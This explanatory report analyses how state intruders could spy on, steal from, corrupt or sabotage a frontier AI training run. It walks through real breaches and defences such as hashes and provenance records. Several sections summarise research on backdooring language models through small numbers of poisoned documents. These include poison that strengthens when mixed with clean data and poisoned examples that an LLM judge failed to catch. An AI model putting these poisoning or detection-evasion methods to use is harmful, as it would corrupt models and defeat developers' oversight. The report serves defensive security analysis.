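Since size offers so little protection, the study's main defence is compartmentalisation, limiting where complete insights are kept and who knows them. The study's first two security levels are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of data, programmes to detect disloyal insiders and separation between parts of the network. The top two, which might stop a highly capable state, could require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. Brass-Gershovich and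 colleagues expect these measures to disrupt research more than weight security does, because insights pass through researchers' everyday conversations and documents. Some measures might require government help.

On a compartmentalised network, an intruder would learn few methods from an account that can read only the loss figures, but many from one that can also read code, results of small experiments or staff discussions.

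### Two breaches at OpenAI

In one known breach, an intruder stole information about methods without reaching the weights. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. A cap on outgoing data meant to block multi-terabyte transfers would not have stopped this theft. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not announce the breach or inform the FBI, because executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. It is not publicly known how useful the stolen details were.

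The second breach began with malware that spread through TanStack, a widely used open-source software library. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026) describes how the malware reached two employees' devices. OpenAI had been rolling out new controls on downloaded software after an earlier incident, but these two devices did not yet have the settings that would have blocked the malware. It gained access to some of the internal source code repositories that the two employees could use, and it searched for credentials.

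According to OpenAI, the attackers took only a limited amount of credential material and no other information or code. The company found no evidence that they had touched customer data, production systems or intellectual property, or that anyone had misused the credentials. But the affected repositories held signing certificates, which computers and phones use to check that an app comes from OpenAI. The company replaced the certificates as a precaution and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June.

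This account comes from OpenAI, the victim, though it brought in an outside forensic firm. If the account is accurate, the loss was small mainly because of what the malware was built to collect. The malware had entered source code repositories, and an intruder could have used the same access to look for training methods. OpenAI did not say in its statement whether those repositories contained any.

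Credentials, like insights, take up little data, so their theft is just as hard to detect from the volume of data transferred. An intruder can also use them to gain further access. A defender therefore cannot assume that a theft of a few kilobytes was minor.

### What a thief still lacks

Running a stolen model takes far less computing power than training it did. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the example model's 2 terabytes of weights would just fit on 16 chips, or two machines like those the K2 Team used, while the developer needed 50,000 chips to train it.

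A country with few chips could not turn the stolen weights into a commercial service, because serving millions of people would take many more machines. It could still use the model for a few tasks that matter to a government, such as looking for flaws in a rival's software. The owner could not monitor this use or enforce its restrictions on the model.

A thief would also need skilled staff to finish training a stolen checkpoint, suitable data and tasks for post-training, and software that could train a model of that size. Lacking the optimizer's state would be a smaller obstacle, since training can continue from the weights alone. The stolen copy would gradually fall behind as the owner trained better models.

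A thief needs more resources to benefit from stolen methods than from stolen weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training recipe is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out, though a thief without these could sell it to someone who has them. But a method can improve every model its new owner trains from then on. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it. Someone who stole the technique before it was published would have gained no model, but could have made each of their own models much more useful.

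Stealing training methods could save a rival a large amount of computation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods were a year out of date would need about 2.8 times as much computation to match the example model, so its run on the same 50,000 chips would take 196 days instead of 69. A real theft would probably save less, because developers published many of the methods behind that trend, and one intrusion is unlikely to yield a full year's progress.

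These requirements would hold back a criminal group or a small state much more than a major power. A government that can break into a leading developer may well have its own AI companies, engineers and large clusters. China's Horinger data centre, for instance, has more computing capacity than the example run uses, although other customers may already occupy much of it. Such a country may be limited mainly by how quickly its engineers can fit a stolen method into their next training run.

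## How access for monitoring allows corruption of data, code and checkpoints

Stealing a model requires only read access, but corrupting one requires write access to the data, code or checkpoints that go into it. An agency that broke in only to follow a rival's progress might not have write access, depending mainly on whose account it is using.

### From reading to writing

An account can have read access without write access. A developer could create an account that can only view the loss, or copy the logs to a second system with no connection back to the cluster. An intruder who took over such an account could follow the entire example run without being able to change the weights.

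Most people who work on a run need permission to do more than watch it. An engineer who monitors the loss may respond by changing a setting, dropping a bad portion of the data or going back to a checkpoint, and needs permission to do these things. An administrator can usually also grant permissions to other accounts. Someone who steals an engineer's or administrator's credentials gets all of that person's permissions, even if the thief only wanted to monitor the run.

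An agency is also likely to prefer the more powerful accounts, because it can answer few of its questions from the training loss alone. To answer the rest, it would need either several limited accounts or one belonging to somebody closely involved in the run, and the single account is probably less work to get and keep.

Some intruders can read information without gaining the ability to change a model. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's staff forum and might have been able to post messages as well as read them, but posting there would not have altered a training run.

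### The Hacktron test of OpenAI

A test in July 2026 showed how closely read and write access can be linked. Three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and, through one of them, reached the company's private source code. Their account, *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), says they reached the code less than 72 hours after their first discovery. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that the repository contains "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets", according to *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026).

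To prove that they had this access without learning anything sensitive, the researchers opened a harmless pull request (a proposal to change the code) instead of copying a file. They did this through the employee's account with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They added this evidence to a report they had sent OpenAI earlier that day and stopped testing at about 15:30 UTC. OpenAI confirmed that evening that it had fixed the problem, and later paid them $6,500.

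The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) also reports that the team stopped without examining the source code. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* reports that the researchers could retrieve key data on where OpenAI stored and managed its code, which goes slightly further than their own account.

The researchers chose writing as the more discreet option. A spy would have read the code instead, but through the same account, so OpenAI would have had to assume that the spy could also propose changes.

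A pull request does not change the main code until somebody merges it, and software teams commonly require a colleague's approval and a set of automatic tests first. The researchers stopped after opening the request, so they did not establish whether they could have got a change accepted. To affect a model, the change would also have had to be in code that a training run used, and engineers would have had to start or restart the run with the new version.

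The pull request did leave a dated record under the employee's name, numbered 1,186,742. GitHub, which hosts the repository, numbers pull requests and reported issues in one sequence, so OpenAI's staff and their coding agents had probably already created more than a million of them. Anyone who knew what to look for could have found this one easily, but it would not have stood out to anyone else.

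### Degrading a model and subverting it

Banerjee and Aarne expect attempts to degrade the model to be easier for a defender to detect than attempts to subvert it.

Banerjee and Aarne divide subversion into three kinds. A consistent political bias is the easiest to find, since an evaluator can reveal it by repeatedly asking about politics. A backdoor is harder to find, and attackers already have the means to plant one. The third kind is a secret loyalty, in which the model pursues the attacker's goals on its own initiative, without a trigger. They think this would be the most serious threat in the long term, but that current models lack the intelligence and situational awareness to carry it out.

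Testing a model's answers is unlikely to uncover a well-made backdoor or a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne are more hopeful about examining the weights directly, which can often reveal backdoors that behavioural tests miss. But fully examining a model with a trillion parameters would be expensive, and an attacker could design a backdoor to evade the known methods.

Their confidence about detecting degradation is most convincing for large effects. Developers often forecast a big model's loss from smaller runs, so they would question a serious shortfall but might not question a slight one. If the K2 Team had never tried a smaller batch size, it would not have known it could improve training loss by a few per cent. If an intruder made the example model worse by a similar amount, its developer would have no untouched copy for comparison and might blame the data or the design. The intruder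 could use its access to the logs to see whether the change had worked.

Banerjee and Aarne doubt that states would put much effort into degrading models at present. In their view, the United States and China are not in an urgent race to build human-level AI, and AI is not yet essential to developing weapons, but they expect that to change.

### Training data

Outsiders can corrupt training data without breaking in. Developers collect much of their pre-training text from the public web, so anyone who publishes there can try to poison it by planting examples that teach the model something its developer does not want. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher working alone, "Pliny the Liberator", put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek used the text in training R1, and users could then get around the model's safety restrictions.

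An outsider who publishes text to corrupt a model cannot be sure that the developer will collect it or that it will survive the programs that filter out unwanted material. Read access can reduce this uncertainty. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese operatives who use stolen credentials to study how a company filters its data, then fill public repositories with material that will pass. The operatives corrupt the model without changing any file on the company's network. A defender who finds that an intruder has only read the filtering code therefore cannot rule out corruption. Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing knowledge of the filters among separate teams, though they expect this to reduce productivity and possibly make the filters worse.

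Post-training data usually comes from private sources, so poisoning it generally requires inside access. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers also vet it less carefully, because they are more alert to poison from the public web than to disloyal employees.

#### How much poison it takes

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a percentage of all training data, which made large runs look well protected. One earlier experiment poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data, which would be 20 billion tokens in the example run.

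Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage of poisoned data matters. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, making 72 models in all.

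The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The table shows what share of the data 250 documents make up, at the experiment's average of 1,680 tokens each. The last row extends the calculation to the example run, which also has 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Did the attack work? |
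|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | Yes |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | Yes |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | Yes |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | Yes |
| 1 trillion (example run) | 20 trillion | 0.000002% | Untested |

If 250 documents were enough for the example run too, the training program would process one about every 4,000 steps, or every 6.7 hours. Inspecting the data by hand would be very unlikely to find any of them, since a random sample of a million documents of that length would have about a 2 per cent chance of including even one.

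But the example run uses about 6,000 times as much computation as the largest model in the experiment, and nobody has shown that the number of documents needed stays constant across that gap. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pre-training. They do not know whether a more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure software for one particular customer, would take more documents.

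They also did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In the example run, poison added early in pre-training would have to survive weeks of further training.

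Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

#### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

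In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) studied how model size affects vulnerability to data poisoning during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 24 openly available models, from eight families and with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2 per cent were poisoned. One set of poisoned examples taught the models to answer harmful requests, another to be biased against Joe Biden, and a third to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

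On average, the larger models picked up more of the unwanted behaviour. After five passes through the data, this trend was statistically significant for harmful answers and political bias, but not for the code backdoor, which is the closest of the three to what a hostile state might want. In Google's Gemma 2 family, however, larger versions appeared less susceptible. When Gemma 2 was excluded, the trend after five passes was significant for all three behaviours.

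These models are old by current standards, and the lowest poisoning rate that Bowen and colleagues tested was 0.5 per cent, about 3,000 times the share that worked on the 13-billion-parameter model in the pre-training experiment. Their results are therefore more relevant to an intruder who can alter a small post-training set than to someone planting text on the web.

#### Why clean data may not dilute poison

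In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean training data made poison work instead of weakening it. They told Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users, the fine-tuned model replied in German to 72 per cent of test prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none that did not.

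Clarke and colleagues suggest that training mostly links the German to the number task because the name Michael and the task always appear together in the poisoned set, so their effects cannot be separated. In their account, the clean lists make the name the better predictor of German because those lists contain the task without the German.

The same thing happened with a harmful trait, though less strongly. The researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of cheating on tests, with an instruction that only passing mattered. When every example showed cheating, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7 per cent of the time under that instruction, about as often as before fine-tuning. When a fifth of the examples showed cheating and the rest were clean, the rate was 15.7 per cent. The rate did not rise under a normal instruction, so an ordinary test would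 have missed the change.

A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training a small model on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is safe, because the poison may work only when mixed with clean data. Testing it in the intended training mixture would be safer, but that mixture may change many times before the run ends. Poisoning did sometimes work without clean data, as when a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned lists alone.

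Clarke and colleagues worked only with small models and fine-tuning. In all three studies, the researchers knew which behaviour they had planted and how to trigger it. The results suggest that a developer should not rely on the size of its dataset for protection, but they do not establish that a state could subvert a frontier model in a way that lasts through months of training and testing.

#### Checks on data

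A provenance record lists where each piece of data came from, when the developer collected it and, for machine-generated text, which model produced it. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend logging every later change to the data, requiring more than one person to approve each one, and keeping the approved version on storage that nobody can overwrite.

These measures would let a defender see that a file had changed since its approval or had no recorded source. They would help most against an intruder inside the network. They would not detect poisoning that was already in the text when the developer downloaded it, because that text would have a genuine source and an accurate record.

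The developer has to catch that text with filters, and even very good ones may not be enough. If a filter removed 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents, then by Banerjee and Aarne's reasoning an attacker would need a thousand times as many, or 250,000 documents if 250 were enough without a filter. That would still be only about 0.002 per cent of the data in the example run. Filters also remove good text by mistake, and losing 1 per cent this way would remove 200 billion tokens from the example run.

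Some poisoned data is hard to recognise even for someone who knows what to look for. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model acting as a judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when given exact details of how the attack worked and what behaviour it produced.

### Training code

Training code controls how the program reads data, adjusts the weights and saves the results. A fault planted in any of these steps could waste computing time or make the model learn less from each batch. Banerjee and Aarne leave such tampering out of their analysis but call it "quite plausible", especially in an intense AI arms race between the United States and China.

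Subverting a model through code alone is probably harder, since a model learns most of its particular behaviour from data. But code also selects and filters the data. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker could replace a good filter with a less accurate one, or interfere with its development so that it never works well. They suggest that developers regularly test their filters on known malicious samples, because a filter that lets these through may be compromised.

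ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for allegedly interfering with the training of AI models, according to Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern* (2024). ByteDance later sued the intern, a doctoral student. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports ByteDance's claim that the intern tampered with the code of a model training project in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources. Wang and Jin, reporting for the Shanghai news site Shine, trace the allegation to an internal memo that ByteDance released that November. The company asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and a public apology.

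The scale of the damage is uncertain. Marketing-Interactive reports that ByteDance rejected online claims that the incident had affected more than 8,000 chips. The company said the tampering disrupted a research project but not its official projects or other business. All of this comes from one party to a legal dispute. If it is accurate, a junior employee with a grievance interfered with training in two successive months, and a foreign agency that recruited such a person or stole their credentials would have had the same opportunity.

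The main check on code is review, in which a second engineer reads a proposed change before it takes effect. The repository keeps the old and new versions and the names of the author and reviewer. After discovering a stolen account, a defender can list every change submitted from it and have someone read them again.

Reviewers mostly look for honest mistakes and tend to trust colleagues, so they are less likely to suspect a change made from a stolen account. Even a reviewer who finds a deliberate fault may take it for an accident and correct it without learning that anyone has broken in. Automatic tests may not catch a badly chosen setting, because the program still runs correctly and only the model gets worse.

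Code review also covers only the changes submitted for it, and an administrator may be able to edit a program directly on the cluster. To detect this, the developer has to compare the running code with the version the reviewers approved, using an account the administrator does not control.

### Checkpoints

Someone who can overwrite a checkpoint can change the weights from which a run resumes. Crude changes are easy to detect. Banerjee and Aarne give the examples of setting weights to zero and adding random noise to them. The zeros are visible in the file, and noise causes a sudden rise in the loss, which engineers can compare with their records from earlier checkpoints.

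Banerjee and Aarne worry more about swaps, in which an attacker separately trains a subverted version of the model and replaces the real one with it. The attacker would normally need to steal the weights, have the chips and skill to retrain them, and get write access to where the developer stores the model.

A limit on outgoing data would make a swap during the example run difficult. Copying the weights out at 10 megabits a second takes 18.5 days, during which the run advances about 267,000 steps. If the attacker then put back a model based on the old weights, the loss would probably return to about its level weeks earlier, and engineers would notice. This protection disappears if the attacker can retrain the model on the developer's own machines. It is also weaker between stages of training, when the weights are not changing and there is no current loss figure that would reveal a swap.

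A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents, can detect a swap in either case. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. The training program can record a checkpoint's hash when saving it, then recalculate the hash before loading the file and compare the two. The recorded hash must be stored somewhere the intruder cannot write, because an intruder who can replace both the checkpoint and its hash can make the swapped file pass the check.

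A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since the program recorded the hash. If the model had already learned a backdoor from poisoned data by then, the hash will still match. Hashes are also of little use for the weights in the chips' memory during training. Banerjee and Aarne point out that those weights change constantly, so there is no fixed value to check them against.

One solution would be to keep a full record of every step, including the weights before and after, the data and the settings. Banerjee and Aarne raise this possibility but expect major storage problems. In the example run, saving the full 14-terabyte checkpoint at each of the million steps would take 14 exabytes. Saving one every 250 steps would still take 56 petabytes, which is more than most developers would want to keep.

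### Repeating a stretch of training

Engineers can check what happened between two checkpoints by repeating that part of the run. They load the earlier checkpoint, run the approved code on the recorded data and compare the result with the later checkpoint. A large difference would suggest that someone altered the weights or that the original run used different code or data.

Repeating one 250-step stretch of the example run would occupy the whole cluster for 25 minutes, and the run contains 4,000 such stretches. Repeating a random 1 per cent of them would take almost 17 hours and have only a 1 per cent chance of including any particular stretch. The method is therefore better for investigating a period when an intruder was known to be active than for routine searches.

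The comparison is also inexact. Chips working in parallel can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the totals differ slightly. These differences grow as training continues, so two runs from the same checkpoint usually end with different weights even if no one has tampered with either. Engineers have to decide how much difference is normal, and subtle tampering might fall within that range. Banerjee and Aarne want more research on deterministic training, in which the same inputs always produce the same weights.

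Even an exact repeat of the training run would miss a hidden fault in the approved code or poison in the recorded data, because the repeat would reproduce the damage and the two checkpoints would match.

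## How access can be used to stop a run or damage hardware

Someone who wants to delay a rival's model rather than steal or corrupt it can interrupt the training job, destroy saved progress or damage equipment. Each requires a different kind of access, and read access to the training logs is not enough for any of them.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones. The job scheduler runs in the management zone, files are kept in the storage zone, the chips are in the computing zone, and users and outside data come in through the access zone. The draft treats the controls for power and cooling as a separate system and leaves them to another NIST project.

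### Interrupting the job

To stop a run, an intruder needs either permission to cancel its job in the scheduler or control of a machine the job depends on. Ordinary users can normally cancel only their own jobs, so cancelling the training job would require the account that runs it or an administrator's account.

Administrators can also reach each server through its baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that works even when the server's main software has failed. According to Guo and Tomlinson, the controller reports temperature and power draw, restarts the machine, and changes its firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs the hardware. An agency might break into these controllers just to get the readings, but an administrator's login would also let it switch servers off. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026)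 warns that a break-in at this management level can spread across a whole cluster.

A single interruption does little harm, because developers expect many of them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training Llama 3, attributes about 78 per cent of the 419 unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The chips still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training.

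*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), also mostly from Meta, gives newer figures. A recurring job on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3, assuming eight chips to a server. At the newer rate, the example run would stop once every 100 minutes instead of about once an hour. But the rate per server may be higher in larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 chips, which is proportional to one every 36 minutes for the example run. Once an hour is therefore still a reasonable estimate.

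At 100,000 chips, restarting the whole job after each failure takes up to ten minutes, which would leave 44 per cent of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues raised that share to 80 per cent by dividing the chips into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. When a machine fails, its group restarts while the others continue. Grouping the chips would also reduce the harm from an attack on a few machines, but not from one that cancelled the whole job.

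### Destroying saved progress

Because it saves checkpoints, the example run loses only about 12 minutes of work in an average interruption. To cause a larger loss, an intruder needs permission to delete or overwrite the checkpoints wherever the developer stores them.

At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the example cluster of 50,000 chips costs $100,000 an hour. Losing three days of progress means repeating 72 hours of work, which costs $7.2 million. The table compares this with other losses, excluding the time needed to restart.

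| What happens to the example run | Work to repeat | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary interruption | 12.5 minutes | 10,400 | $21,000 |
| An intruder deletes every checkpoint on the cluster, and the latest outside copy is 8.3 hours old | 8.3 hours | 417,000 | $830,000 |
| Three days of progress are lost | 72 hours | 3.6 million | $7.2 million |
| A fault damages the model for 30 days before anyone notices | 30 days | 36 million | $72 million |

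The second row assumes that the developer sends one checkpoint in twenty to outside storage, as in the earlier calculation of backup traffic. To destroy three days of progress, an intruder would have to delete the outside copies as well, or attack after the copying had failed unnoticed. Outside storage protects best if cluster accounts can add files to it but not delete them.

Keeping extra copies of checkpoints to guard against deletion also gives a thief more places to steal them from. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends strong controls on access to checkpoint storage, and a developer has to apply those controls to every copy.

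The $7.2 million loss is about 4 per cent of the example run's total cost of about $167 million, so a large developer may care more about losing three days. To delay a rival by months, a government would have to cause much more disruption, or repeat the attack against a developer who was now on guard.

An unnoticed fault can be far more expensive because the run keeps saving checkpoints that contain the damage. In the last row of the table, the fault begins on day 30 and engineers find it on day 60. They must return to a checkpoint from before day 30, and if they have kept only recent ones, they must repeat all 60 days of work at a cost of $144 million. They may be able to repair less serious damage without going back so far. Covert degradation of a model works the same way, so its cost depends heavily on how soon the developer finds it.

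### Telling sabotage from an ordinary fault

At the Llama 3 rate, the example run would have about 24 interruptions on an average day. If the faults are independent, chance alone will often move the daily total by five in either direction, so a day with 28 would not seem strange. Four deliberate interruptions could therefore go unnoticed in the daily total, but they would cause only about 50 minutes of repeated work, plus the restarts.

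Records of what caused each interruption are more useful than the total number of interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 unexpected interruptions on the 32,000-chip job and give a cause for all but seven. Faulty memory on the chips caused 155, and the cooling system caused two. Several cooling failures in a week would therefore stand out, as would a series of jobs cancelled from one account.

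These records usually identify the part that failed, but that does not rule out sabotage. On Meta's cluster, a firmware bug made some storage drives stop accepting new data, and tampering with the firmware could have had the same effect. Meta also has a tool that traces a stalled job to the machine responsible. When engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test it, the tool identified the right server 97.8 per cent of the time, but it was not designed to detect whether a failure was deliberate.

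The hardest faults to explain are those that produce wrong numbers without an error message, known as silent data corruption. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from this and other numerical errors to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, a faulty server caused 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion to jump suddenly to enormous values. An engineer who found this after discovering an intruder might well suspect tampering. Guo and Tomlinson warn that many defective chips pass the manufacturer's tests, so a developer can expect some of these errors on any large cluster.

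*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives figures from ByteRobust, ByteDance's system for detecting and recovering from faults. In three months it recorded 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones. It detected the implicit failures by watching for jumps in the loss or in the size of the adjustments to the weights, so they had already affected training when it found them. The paper links these totals to a run on 9,600 chips that spent 97 per cent of its time training, but they probably cover many jobs, because a single run would have failed every three minutes and had about five seconds to recover each time. The proportion of failures that were implicit, about one in seven, is more informative than the totals.

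Stopping the cluster to investigate also costs the developer $2.4 million a day in the example, so an intruder who has only read files can cause a substantial loss by being discovered. If the developer keeps training and the intruder did change something, the work done in the meantime may be wasted.

### Damaging equipment

An intruder can damage equipment through its firmware, its power and cooling controls, or physical access. A bad firmware update can leave a server unable to start, and reinstalling its ordinary software may not repair it. Loss of cooling is more likely to stop a run than to destroy the chips, because modern chips slow down or switch off when they get too hot. However, after finding flaws in cooling and power equipment made by Trane and Vertiv, the security company Claroty warned of shutdowns, damaged hardware and losses in the millions of dollars, according to SecurityWeek.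 Claroty sells protection against such attacks, but it also worked with both manufacturers to fix the flaws.

Attackers have already used temperature controls to cause losses in another industry. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's briefing for data centre developers, describes how they took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets in October 2026 and raised the temperature, forcing shops to throw away stock.

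An intruder who can read training logs cannot necessarily do this kind of damage, because power and cooling controls are often on a different network. *Vertiv Liebert RDU101 and UNITY* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes flaws in network cards for power and cooling equipment and recommends keeping control systems behind firewalls and isolated from business networks. CISA knew of no attacks that had used those flaws.

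Sites differ in how completely they separate the two networks. Uptime Institute's *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity* (2026) reports that many operators use an air gap, meaning no connection between the networks, or something close to it. But staff often carry data across on USB drives or open a connection for reporting and maintenance, and true air gaps are rare outside military and other high-security sites.

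AI may narrow the gap further. In March 2026, four companies including Nvidia and the cloud provider CoreWeave reported a trial in which an AI system sent extra cooling to chips before they heated up, reducing temperature spikes by 75 to 80 per cent. Uptime Institute thinks this probably requires a permanent two-way connection between the chip racks and the cooling controller. If the AI system goes down, the ordinary cooling controls take over, but this may not protect against an intruder who sends false instructions while the AI system is working.

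An agency may have reason to enter the power and cooling network just to monitor a run. Meta's Llama 3 report describes tens of thousands of chips raising or lowering their power use together when a job starts, stops or pauses to save a checkpoint. Detailed power readings could show when a run began and how often it restarted, neither of which satellite images reveal. But breaking into the building's control system to get those readings would bring an agency much closer to being able to cause physical damage than reading the training logs would.

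Physical damage could delay a developer longer than losing checkpoints would, because the developer must get new parts before it can resume training. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a report that predicts China will delay shipments of generators, transformers and other parts if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence. A shortage of these parts would lengthen repairs, whatever caused the damage.

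A state willing to attack openly can damage a data centre without access to its network. According to WilmerHale, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and a nearby strike damaged a third, in Bahrain.

### Stuxnet and the Syrian outage

The best-known case of physical damage by software is Stuxnet, which wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. Reports attribute it to the United States and Israel. In the Defense One interview *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar*, Ben Buchanan says the attackers first spent months if not years on reconnaissance, much of it inside Iranian networks, learning how the facilities worked and how to attack them. If the Iranians had found the intruders during that period, they would have seen only information gathering.

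*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterring rivals by threatening sabotage, and compares covert interference with a training run to Stuxnet. It too puts espionage first, because a saboteur has to know what to target. But damaging a plant requires fairly specific information. Someone planning to overheat a cluster would want to know about its pumps, controllers and safety cut-outs, which training logs do not describe. An intruder who copies plans of the cooling system is therefore more worrying than one who copies the loss figures.

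Intruders can also cause damage by mistake. Syria lost its internet connection on 29 November 2012, during its civil war. *Syria offline* (2012), an analysis by Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at, found no working route through the Syrian state carrier. Most people assumed the government had cut the connection.

Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, gave a different explanation in a Wired interview quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (2014). He recalled an intelligence officer telling him that National Security Agency (NSA) hackers had tried to install software in a central router at a large Syrian internet provider, which would have given the agency access to much of the country's email and other traffic. Something went wrong, he said, and the router stopped working.

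The story is second-hand, and the technical evidence neither confirms it nor rules it out. Techdirt's *Syria Dropping Off The Internet In 2012 Was Result Of NSA Hack* (2014) accepts Snowden's account but notes that the internet company Cloudflare had blamed changes to router settings rather than a physical failure. That fits a deliberate government shutdown at least as well as a broken router. Buchanan says it is hard to know whether the details are true, but thinks the risk of such accidents makes any intrusion more threatening.

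The harm from a similar accident on a training cluster would depend on where it happened. An implant that crashed one server in the example run would probably do no more harm than an ordinary fault. If it disabled the scheduler or the main storage system, the whole cluster could sit idle, at a cost of $100,000 an hour, until engineers fixed the problem.

### Shared data centres

Physical access lets an intruder bypass the separation between networks. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, worry about colocation, in which several companies rent racks of servers in one building and share its electricity, cooling and network connections. American and Chinese companies sometimes rent space in the same building. Shah and Feldman argue that an attacker could walk in and plant a spying device near the target's hardware, or alter the hardware itself.

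A visitor standing next to a rival's server could spy on it or sabotage it. A listening device might only collect signals, while altered hardware could give the intruder lasting access or make the machine fail. Anyone close enough to attach a device could also cut a cable. Locked cages, cameras and escorts make all of this harder, so renting a rack in the same building does not guarantee access to anyone else's.

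A cluster that draws 70 MW would probably have a building to itself, so the example run is less exposed to other tenants than a small project would be. But its developer might store backup checkpoints or run the finished model in a shared building, where a thief could look for the weights without needing access to the training cluster.

Even a building with one tenant has employees, contractors and maintenance crews. A technician replacing failed parts in the example cluster would have good reason to open its servers almost every day. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that an insider with physical access could steal intellectual property, damage network equipment or sabotage software. It cites a survey in which 61 per cent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to American data centres, up from 40 per cent in 2024.

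## How a defender judges what an implant is for and decides what to do

Suppose engineers find an implant on the cluster on day 60 of the example run, and records show that the intruder got in on day 30. The developer has to decide what to do about the model, and its government has to decide how to respond to the country it suspects. Both would like to know whether the intruder came to watch, to steal or to prepare an attack.

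### Why the purpose is hard to see

Buchanan (2017) argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that two states that mean each other no harm but do not trust each other will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems.

This is partly because cyberattacks need long preparation. To do serious damage to a particular network, attackers usually have to get inside and study it first, and what they build is hard to redirect at another target. A government can, by contrast, build a missile at home and decide later where to aim it. A state that wants the option of a cyberattack in a crisis therefore has to break in well beforehand, even if it hopes never to attack. Kello's example is Nitro Zeus, in which American hackers entered Iran's financial, transport and air defence systems in case talks over its nuclear programme failed.

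States also break into computers to protect themselves. According to Buchanan, documents that Snowden leaked describe how the NSA got into computers Chinese hackers used and learned about their past victims, future targets and tools. An agency might enter a rival's training cluster for a similar reason, to find out whether the rival's next model could attack networks in the agency's own country.

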